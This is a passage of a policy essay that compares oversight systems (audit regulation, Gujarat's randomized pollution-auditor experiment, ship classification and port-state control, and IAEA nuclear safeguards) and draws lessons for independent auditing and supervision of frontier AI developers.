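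The PCAOB has kept its legal duties, so by one measure it has survived. But the SEC appoints its board and approves its budget, and can therefore make it stricter or more lenient without a new law. A government supervisor can strengthen a private overseer, as the SEC did when it forced the NASD to become stricter in the 1990s, but it can also weaken one by changing course.

### The Gujarat experiment

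After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had asked Congress to make companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress declined. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

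Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting factories to hire certified auditors, who were supposed to measure emissions three times a year. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

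The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 in a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. From the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

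Near the end of the second year, the researchers ran the same back-checks on plants in the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limits was 28.8 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks. In the reformed system this gap was 23.4 points smaller, at about 5 points, so false reports of compliance had fallen by about 80%.

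Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution under the reformed rules. So the reform changed how existing auditors behaved, rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely moved, because only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. They may have done so because the regulator was far more likely to penalize extreme violations severely. In its records, plants at more than ten times the limit faced closure warnings or had their utilities disconnected over 70%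 of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants just above the limit.

A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of this reduction, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings. The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

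The reform introduced random assignment, central pay and back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period the back-checkers might have started colluding with auditors too.

### What carries over to AI

Auditors in Gujarat's old system already faced rotation and the threat of losing their licence, two safeguards that people often suggest for AI auditors. These safeguards did not keep auditors honest while plants could choose whom to pay. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on those two rules alone. It also supports paying evaluators from a common fund and having a second team repeat a random sample of their tests.

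Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all able to take the same measurements, but few organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. Each would also need time to learn how a lab works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when that is so. Even then, with three qualified evaluators and six labs, each evaluator and lab would know they were likely to be paired again soon.

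Violations would also be harder to measure in AI. Particle emissions from a chimney have a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, so a back-check can show that an auditor was wrong. Two teams that test an AI model may disagree because they asked it different questions, or because the lab changed it between tests. If they use the same flawed test, both will be wrong, as INPO and the NRC were at Davis-Besse. Back-checks would therefore mainly catch evaluators who invent or soften results.

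Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that sometimes cut off their electricity. Honest reports about AI models would probably have less effect if no one acted on them.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors of AI also need to explain how much an audit proves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly judge a particular system. This matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading labs.

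The third and fourth levels would require auditors to assume even less. At the fourth, they could rule out any material deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet, so a determined lab could mislead its auditors, as Boeing misled the FAA about MCAS, and still pass.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and new checks after major releases or incidents.

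The levels describe how much an auditor can see, but an auditor with excellent access can still soften a report to keep a client. The paper therefore also recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient firm. It treats new ways of paying auditors as an urgent research question. Several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more demand for audits, though their criticism of client-paid auditing runs against that interest.

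They also call for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The recommendation appeared in January 2026, a month after the PCAOB voted to cut its budget and staff.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

Another proposal relies on competition among private inspectors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed it with Jack Clark of Anthropic in *Regulatory Markets*. The government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private bodies, now usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each IVO works out its own methods for checking those outcomes, and developers must buy oversight from a licensed IVO. Supporters expect IVOs to understand the technology better than a government agency would and to update their methods faster.

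In policy analyst Dean Ball's version, the scheme would be optional, and a developer that met an IVO's standards would gain protection from some lawsuits over users' misuse of its models. The non-profit Fathom turned this approach into model legislation. In the Washington Examiner article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, Fathom compares an IVO's work to a crash test of the product, not to an audit of whether a lab kept its promises.

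The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026 and since revised, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the July version required them to hire licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office, collected praise for the bill from Fathom and others, though the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, where Brundage works, wanted some auditing rules clarified.

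Connecticut has gone furthest. A law enacted in spring 2026 set up a multi-year pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs. Their certificates will help a company defend itself in court but will not fully protect it. A California bill that offered stronger protection failed.

The Institute for Law & AI objects that under these plans developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers, as companies do with their auditors. Shipping has long had this problem, because shipowners choose among competing inspectors.

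The government can withdraw a lenient IVO's licence only if it notices the leniency. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* compares the use of IVOs to regulation that sets an outcome, such as an emissions level or an accident rate, and leaves the methods to others. A government can measure emissions and count accidents every year, but an AI catastrophe may be so rare that strict and lenient IVOs have identical records until one happens.

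Withdrawing a licence is also harder when few firms can do the work. Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms. In 2005, amid worries about losing another, prosecutors settled with KPMG over illegal tax shelters for $456 million instead of indicting it. A state with five or fewer approved IVOs might also hesitate to withdraw a licence. If the government or a common fund assigned and paid the IVOs, they could still develop their own methods but wouldn't have to please the labs.

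### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooked a danger would have to pay for the damage, whereas a lenient IVO might lose nothing. The institute argues that insurers also reduce risk to win customers with cheaper policies. Car insurers, for example, provide safety training and devices that monitor driving.

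Insurance works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to pay for. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. An essay in Fortune (2026) observes that outsiders also have no independent way to tell whether a frontier lab's safety practices are excellent or mediocre.

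An insurer has less incentive to require precautions against disasters that would cause far more damage than its policy covers. Suppose an accident would cause $50 billion of damage, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and falls under a policy that pays at most $1 billion. A precaution that halved the chance would save society an average of $25 million a year but save the insurer only $500,000, so the insurer would have little reason to insist on it if it cost $5 million. A higher limit would help, but an insurer cannot pay out more than it is worth, and it could collect premiums for many years before a disaster bankrupted it.

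Trout (2024) instead proposes a government programme to cover losses from AI disasters. Developers of large models would have to join and pay a fee based on their risk, which could reward precautions directly. A government can cover far larger losses than an insurer can, though Trout accepts that even governments could not pay for an existential catastrophe. Somebody would also have to measure each lab's risk to set the fee.

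Insurance therefore still needs good inspectors, but the insurer can hire them instead of the company being inspected. Before setting a premium, an insurer that expects to pay for accidents wants an evaluator to find problems. American nuclear power already works partly this way, because the utilities' insurer uses INPO's grades to set premiums. An insurer could use an evaluator's reports in the same way for ordinary AI failures, such as faulty code that damages a customer's business. For catastrophes, premiums can supplement but not replace a regulator's power to stop a model.

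### Supervisors who stay

Governments can avoid private inspectors altogether by using their own, as bank regulators do. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned to each of the eight largest American banking groups. Such supervisors receive daily, weekly and quarterly reports, attend meetings and can demand almost any document. Some American examiners work permanently in the banks' offices, though British supervisors mostly do not. The NRC also stations inspectors at nuclear plants.

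An auditor usually reviews decisions after they are made, whereas a supervisor can ask questions beforehand. Supervision would therefore be useful at labs that run powerful models internally for months before releasing them. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine auditing systems and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and information was sensitive. It recommends that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could audit company governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. However, the comparison covers what governments do and does not measure which systems work best.

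The cost is manageable because there are so few frontier labs. A team of 20 at each of six labs would total 120 people. Paying each of them the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer would cost $120 million a year, about a third of the PCAOB's budget. Government pay rules would make it hard to offer such salaries without a special law. Giving more people access to a lab's models would also increase the risk of theft, so supervisors would do best to run sensitive tests on the lab's premises.

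Constant contact can make supervisors sympathetic to the company, and some may hope to work there later. Peter Wills, who has proposed this kind of supervision for AI, suggests moving supervisors to another company at least every five years and making them wait several years before joining a company they supervised. He also recommends examining the same issue at several companies at once, which makes it easier to notice if one is getting gentler treatment.

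Close supervision does not guarantee action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough about the problems they found. Supervisors at an AI lab would need clear authority to halt the use of a model, and their superiors' support when they did so.

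## Merchant shipping: competing inspectors and competing flags

A shipowner can choose both the ship's inspector and the country that sets its legal requirements, and can change either later. A public company can choose its auditor, but it can't easily choose which country's law governs its accounts.

Every merchant ship is registered in a country, its flag state, which must ensure that the ship meets international safety rules. Open registries, such as those of Panama and Liberia, earn fees by registering ships whose owners are based elsewhere. Few flag states employ enough surveyors to cover ships worldwide, so many delegate the work to classification societies. These private bodies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping (ABS), write technical rules for hulls and machinery and survey ships against them. A ship that passes is "in class". The shipowner pays the society,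 which usually checks the ship against its own rules and the flag state's requirements on the same visit.

Insurers generally refuse to cover a ship without a certificate from a classification society, which makes the certificate valuable. Port states, the countries where a ship calls, can also send inspectors aboard and detain the ship until the owner repairs it.

Classification societies compete for owners' fees, and open registries compete for ships. An owner who thinks a society is demanding too much new steel can approach another, and an owner who dislikes a flag's strict rules can register the ship elsewhere.

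### The Erika

On 12 December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two in a storm off Brittany. It was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, which polluted several hundred kilometres of coast. France's standing commission on accidents at sea (CPEM) traced the ship's history in its *Report of the Enquiry into the Sinking of the Erika*. In 24 years the Erika had gone through eight names, three open registries, four classification societies and four management companies. Its owner was a Maltese company controlled by two Liberian companies, and the commission could not establish with certainty who was behind them.

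The ship's weak point was a pair of ballast tanks, which hold seawater to keep an empty tanker stable. In April 1997 Bureau Veritas, the society that then classed the Erika, found them in unacceptable condition. The ship's manager approached an Italian society, RINA, whose surveyor spent two days aboard in February 1998. The surveyor reported holes in the main deck, where the plating had lost 18% to 68% of its thickness, and judged the ship unacceptable without major repairs.

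The manager put off the move to RINA but completed it that June. Over the summer a shipyard in Montenegro replaced some of the steel, in places using 12 mm plate instead of 16 mm. RINA's surveyor was not present for all of the work. RINA then gave the Erika its highest class.

Port inspectors also examined the ship eight times between April 1996 and November 1999 and detained it twice. Oil companies, which vet tankers before hiring them, sent inspectors seven times in about its last year. None of these inspectors examined the structure inside the ballast tanks, because tankers are usually loading or unloading during such visits. The 15 inspections therefore added almost no evidence about the condition of those tanks beyond RINA's certificate.

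When ports rely on each other's results, a careless inspection can undo a careful one. In May 1998 Norwegian inspectors found 11 deficiencies on the ship, including hull corrosion, and asked other ports to give it priority for inspection. A year later inspectors in Sardinia recorded an "extended" inspection, although they had looked only at the ship's certificates. They reported no deficiencies, which cancelled the priority.

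Malta, the flag state, also did nothing when RINA found serious failings in August 1999 at the company that managed the Erika and recommended that Malta suspend the company's safety certificate. That November a RINA surveyor saw a corroded ladder and worn steel in the ballast tanks and asked for new measurements by the end of January. The ship was still in class when it sank less than three weeks after the survey.

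BP refused to approve the Erika in November 1999, and Shell considered it too old to charter, but Total hired it four times that year. The commission noted that freight rates for heavy fuel oil covered an owner's costs only if the owner cut maintenance drastically. Careful charterers could protect themselves, but the ship stayed in business as long as others paid those rates.

### The Prestige

In February 2000, ABS proposed that the leading societies jointly tighten their rules for old tankers. It wanted yearly inspections of ballast tanks in ships over 15 years old, two surveyors at major surveys, and computer modelling of metal fatigue. The other societies rejected or postponed some of these ideas, weakened others and agreed to phase in the rest. ABS had said the changes were needed immediately, but it did not adopt any of them alone. A society that acted alone would have risked losing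 shipowners to its competitors.

ABS also announced that it would review the records of the 900 ships in its class that were more than 20 years old. According to the US Second Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), it never did so in any meaningful way.

One of those old ships was the Prestige, a Bahamas-flagged tanker launched in 1976 and classed by ABS throughout its service. It completed its last five-yearly survey on 19 May 2001 with only one surveyor present at a time, and the rule requiring two took effect on 1 July. In November 2002 the hull failed, and the ship sank six days later, 140 miles off the Spanish coast.

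The Prestige's failure began in a tank that ABS had not inspected at the yearly survey six months earlier. ABS's proposed rule would not have required that inspection, because it covered only tanks used solely for ballast, and this one could also hold cargo. ABS had recognised the gap in October 2001, after another tanker nearly broke up, but had not yet closed it. According to ABS, as reported by MarineLink, port inspectors had boarded the Prestige five times since 1998 and found only four minor deficiencies.

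Competition among classification societies may have affected the Prestige even though its owner had not looked for a lenient one. Competition gave each society a reason to delay adopting a stricter rule until the others accepted it.

### Who pays when an inspector is wrong

French courts convicted RINA, Total and representatives of the ship's owner and manager of pollution from the Erika. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the convictions on 25 September 2012. Damages in the criminal case came to €203.8 million, according to IOPC Funds (2019), the international bodies that compensate victims of oil spills. According to a summary in the CML CMI Database of maritime cases, Total was convicted because it had not followed its own vetting procedures, which would have shown that the Erika was unfit for Atlantic storms.

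Spain had less success in the United States. It sought more than $1 billion from ABS over the Prestige, according to the Southern District of New York's *Reino De Espana v. Bureau of Shipping, et al* (2010). ITIC, a marine insurer, reports that the district court held that ABS owed Spain no duty and called imposing one an "unwarranted expansion" of liability. In August 2012 the Second Circuit left that question open but ruled against Spain because Spain had not produced enough evidence that ABS was reckless. Spain had conceded that ordinary negligence was not enough.

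The Second Circuit also gave weight to industry practice. In 2000, no classification society used fatigue modelling when surveying existing ships, which made it harder to call ABS reckless for not requiring it. Common standards can therefore protect an inspector that does no more than its competitors. An AI evaluator that missed a danger could similarly argue that it had used the same tests as everyone else.

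Societies have also claimed immunity from lawsuits on the grounds that they act for a flag state. In 2019 the Cour de cassation rejected this defence in a French suit over the Prestige. The court held that a society can share the flag state's immunity when it issues certificates on that state's behalf, but not when it classes a ship under a contract with the owner (CML CMI Database). In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice let victims of a ferry disaster that killed more than 1,000 people sue RINA in Italy (Agence Europe, *Italian companies which certified a sinking Panamanian vessel may be brought to...*). These rulings let claims go ahead without deciding whether the societies were at fault.

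Without waiting for the courts, the European Union sped up the retirement of single-hull tankers after the Erika spill and barred them from bringing heavy fuel oil to its ports after the Prestige spill. A classification society now needs the European Commission's recognition to inspect ships on behalf of EU flag states. The Commission can fine a society that performs badly or withdraw its recognition, so a society risks losing more than an owner's fee.

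### Making it harder to switch

The leading societies belong to the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose common technical rules reduce what an owner can gain by switching. IACS also restricts switching. Under its *Procedure for Transfer of Class* (2021), a ship aged 15 or more cannot join a new society until the old one has completed every overdue survey and confirmed every overdue repair. For a younger ship, the new society may do this work, but to the old one's specifications. The old society must make its survey records, including steel measurements, available within a month. EU law also requires the new society to give the flag state three working days to comment before it issues a certificate.

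An owner can therefore no longer escape an overdue repair by moving between these societies. But the rule might not have saved the Erika, because RINA's surveyor had already described the corrosion and RINA accepted the ship after poor repairs. Owners can still move to a society that does not follow the IACS procedure.

IACS can also investigate its members. After the Prestige sank, IACS audited ABS's surveys of the ship and interviewed the surveyors. Observers from the EU, the Bahamas and the United Nations' shipping agency accompanied the auditors at ABS's request, MarineLink reported.

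### How ports put pressure on flags

European maritime authorities signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (MoU) in 1982 to coordinate their port inspections. It now has 27 active members, including Canada. According to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), inspectors made 16,474 visits in 2025 and found deficiencies on 60% of them. They detained ships on 688 visits (4.18%), and members banned ships from their ports 19 times. Most of the recent bans followed repeated detentions. A ship earns nothing while detained, and a ban keeps it out of ports across the region.

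Inspectors enter their results in a shared database, which they use to decide which ships to visit next. They inspect a high-risk ship about every six months but may leave a low-risk one alone for two or three years. A ship's rating depends partly on its flag and its classification society, so an owner who chooses good ones saves time in port. The public can look up the results for any ship.

The group also ranks flags on a White, Grey or Black List, using three years of inspections. It treats a detention rate of 7% as the limit and allows for chance. A flag with N inspections goes on the Black List if its detentions exceed

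0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

Inspectors checked ships flying the flag of the Comoros 254 times between 2023 and 2025 and detained them 59 times. A 7% detention rate would have produced about 18 detentions, and the formula sets the limit at 25.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1,163 | 15 | 1.3% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
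| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The 7% limit is lenient because the average rate is only about 4%. Panama does worse than average and is still on the White List. The list therefore puts strong pressure on the worst flags but little on large, mediocre ones.

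The Paris MoU also ranks classification societies, counting only detentions for which it holds the society partly responsible. Over the same three years, DNV, a large Norwegian society, had 26 such detentions in 18,350 inspections, or about one in 700. A group of small societies not named in the ranking had 35 in 342, or about one in ten. Some of this gap probably arises because owners with bad ships have the most reason to choose an undemanding society.

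Detention rates can't show how much the inspections improve safety. Inspectors pick risky ships, so better targeting raises the rate even if the ships stay the same. The rate rose from 2.99% in 2019 to 4.18% in 2025, and the Paris MoU worries that standards may be slipping, though it found no single type of fault behind the increase. Malta's record suggests a flag can do well under this system, but Malta also joined the EU in 2004 and had to apply EU shipping laws.

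Owners can also send bad ships to other regions. The detention rate around the Black Sea, which has its own inspection agreement, reached 9.07% in 2025, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*.

Even so, European governments can use the Paris agreement to make Cameroon's flag expensive for shipowners, although they cannot make Cameroon inspect its ships. Governments that control access to a valuable market can discipline companies whose home government will not, provided those companies want access to that market. The EU's list of banned airlines works the same way in aviation, as do the ozone treaty's limits on trade with non-members.

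### The shadow fleet

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the EU barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian oil for other countries unless it sold below a set price. Many buyers in Asia were willing to pay more. Traders bought hundreds of tankers, many of them old, and ran them without the main Western insurers and often without the leading classification societies. People in the industry call these ships the shadow fleet.

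Suppose good maintenance and insurance cost a shipowner an extra $2 million a year, and access to European ports is worth $3 million. The owner gains $1 million a year by staying in the regulated system. But if sanctioned oil pays $5 million a year more than other cargo, the owner does better to leave. Stricter port inspections would not bring the ship back, because they would make staying more expensive. As more ships leave, it also becomes profitable to run registries, insurers and classification societies for them, which makes leaving easier for the next owner.

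The Paris MoU suspended Russia in May 2022, so a tanker can load at a Russian Baltic port and sail past the coasts of several members to India without meeting a Paris MoU inspector. The group's 2025 report warns that such ships may be substandard and escape its inspections because they don't call at members' ports. Members detained oil tankers on just 2.7% of visits in 2025, but that figure covers only tankers that came into port.

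Coastal states have much weaker powers over a ship that is just passing. French courts could try the Erika case, although the ship sank outside France's territorial waters, because the spill had caused serious damage. That power helps punish a polluter but does little to stop a rusty tanker before it spills oil. Some ships use false flags, claiming to belong to a registry that never accepted them. Other countries then have no flag state to complain to, though their navies gain a legal reason to board. If one of these tankers broke up, its insurer might be unable or unwilling to pay, and much of the cost could fall on taxpayers and on the international compensation funds, which oil importers finance.

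Sanctions, not safety inspections, drove these ships out. Governments put pressure on Russia by restricting the insurance and other shipping services that had kept tankers within the safety system. The sanctions may have been justified, but they weakened oversight of the ships most likely to need it. Governments that use market access to enforce AI safety rules would face a similar trade-off if they also used it to punish a rival country.

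## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting states that can refuse or leave

Nuclear inspectors look for governments that secretly turn nuclear material into bombs, and leave reactor safety mostly to national regulators. Unlike a port, which can detain an unsafe tanker because the ship is in its waters, they have to enter the country they are checking. Its government can turn them away or quit the treaty that obliges it to admit them.

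The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China keep their nuclear weapons because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they kept the right to civil nuclear technology, and every member promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five ignore their promise to negotiate.

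The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Of the 35 governments on its Board, 13 hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA cannot punish states itself, but if the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The Council's five permanent members, any of which can veto sanctions, are also the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons.

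A member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The agency checks material only at particular facilities there, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. In the five recognised nuclear powers, it inspects only selected civil sites.

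### Counting plutonium

A government without nuclear weapons must declare all its nuclear material and keep accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and between visits they rely on seals and cameras. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships out 30 kg. It should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 82 kg, the government has to explain the 8 kg difference.

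The IAEA calls eight kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. The *Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA (2022), also sets amounts for other materials and a goal for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
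| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

Uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. The detection goals depend on how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. A glossary passage quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* assumes that the state has already built the other parts of the bomb and practised with dummy components. The state would then need only seven to ten days to make a weapon from plutonium already in metal form, so a well-prepared government could finish between two monthly inspections.

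The material in large plants is also hard to measure precisely enough. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% error in its annual balance is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Cameras, seals and more frequent balances reduce this problem but do not remove it.

Even so, measuring a physical quantity makes it possible to show that a government's declaration is false. Two laboratories can measure the same sample, and governments that distrust each other can check the arithmetic. Some people proposing an "IAEA for AI" have looked for something comparable to measure. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) mentions plans to monitor advanced chips as the agency monitors uranium.

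### Iraq and the limits of a declaration

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969. In 1981 Israel bombed a research reactor there, and Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors kept visiting the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, where they checked the declared fuel and found it in order. Iraq was doing some of the secret work in other buildings at the same centre, but the inspectors never saw it.

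The programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and let inspectors go wherever they wanted. Iraq said it had nothing to declare. In June, inspectors used satellite images and help from a defector to catch up with a convoy of lorries carrying calutrons, huge magnetic machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium in the 1940s. Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of the inspectors as they took photographs. In September another team found documents about bomb design, and Iraq held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors refused to give the documents back.

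The IAEA Board found Iraq in breach in July 1991. Inspectors then destroyed equipment and buildings, and by early 1994 they had removed the last of Iraq's bomb-grade fuel. Iraq later admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to make a bomb from that fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards. Wartime bombing interrupted the programme. Inspectors checking the accounts would eventually have discovered the theft, but they came only about twice a year and might have been too late.

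Iraq had shown that the agency could verify a declaration without learning whether it was complete. In 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol, a voluntary model agreement. States that sign must also declare their uranium mines, enrichment research and factories for sensitive equipment. Inspectors can ask to see undeclared places, often with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples. By about 2021 the IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. A government that plans to cheat can avoid these extra checks by not signing.

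Iraq also shows that inspectors can be right and still make no difference. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, partly on the grounds that Iraq was hiding such a programme, and their own search found no active programme.

### North Korea: detection without enforcement

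North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspections begin until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, producing about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped equipment at its Yongbyon plant and sent the samples to laboratories. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, which the separation process removes, so the amount of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

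This proved that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. It could have been a few grams or enough for a bomb. American satellite photographs showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden the waste, which could have shown the amount. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, called them military sites, and on 12 March gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

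The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal but imposed no sanctions. China opposed them, and American officials had to consider a possible war with a country whose artillery could hit Seoul. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, with one day of the notice period left.

In October 1994 the United States agreed to supply oil and help build two reactors less suited to making weapons material. In return, North Korea froze its plutonium production. Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years, but construction of the new reactors fell far behind schedule. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of a secret uranium programme, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT. It claimed that it had only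 one day of notice left to serve because it had served the rest in 1993. Treaty members have never settled whether the withdrawal was legal.

The Board reported North Korea to the Council again in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. North Korea had tested five more by the end of 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

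The inspectors had warned of a problem 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. In Becker's formula, the probability of detection was high, but the penalty that should have followed was missing. The 1994 agreement did delay the program, since North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon while the freeze lasted. Other governments also learned from it that threatening to leave could bring concessions.

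### Iran: a deal that its enforcer abandoned

An exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed secret Iranian nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA then inspected and found that Iran had broken its obligations. In 2006 its Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which told Iran to halt some nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency, and imposed several rounds of sanctions when Iran did not comply.

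The sanctions led to negotiations and, in 2015, to a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to keep no more than 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and to enrich it to no more than 3.67%. It also accepted closer inspections than almost any other country had. In exchange, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

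The United States left the deal in May 2018, after a change of president. The Trump administration complained that the deal did not restrict Iran's nuclear programme enough and did not cover its missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Some critics also doubted that inspectors could find a hidden site. But the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits, and Iran continued to do so for about a year after the withdrawal. Wasil and colleagues write that Iran began to reduce its compliance as the renewed American sanctions took effect. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% needed for weapons.

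In the repeated games described earlier, cooperation depends on a reward, and the United States removed Iran's reward while Iran was still cooperating. Supporters of the exit could reply that the limits would have started to expire within a decade anyway. The deal still failed this field's test of stability, because it could not survive an election in the country whose sanctions supported it.

The agency had spent years investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites in Iran, and on 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach over them. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The UN sanctions that the Council had suspended under the 2015 deal returned later in 2025.

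The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the attacks. At 60%, this would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or 10.6 times the significant quantity of 25 kg, which is why officials speak of enough material for ten bombs after further enrichment. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, the agency believes that more than 200 kg is still at one site, but it cannot check.

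By November 2025, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting halted all inspections in Iran until early June, when a team visited the Bushehr nuclear power station (IAEA, 2026). The agency has inspected nowhere else since. Its most recent visit to Bushehr was on 12–15 September (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026).

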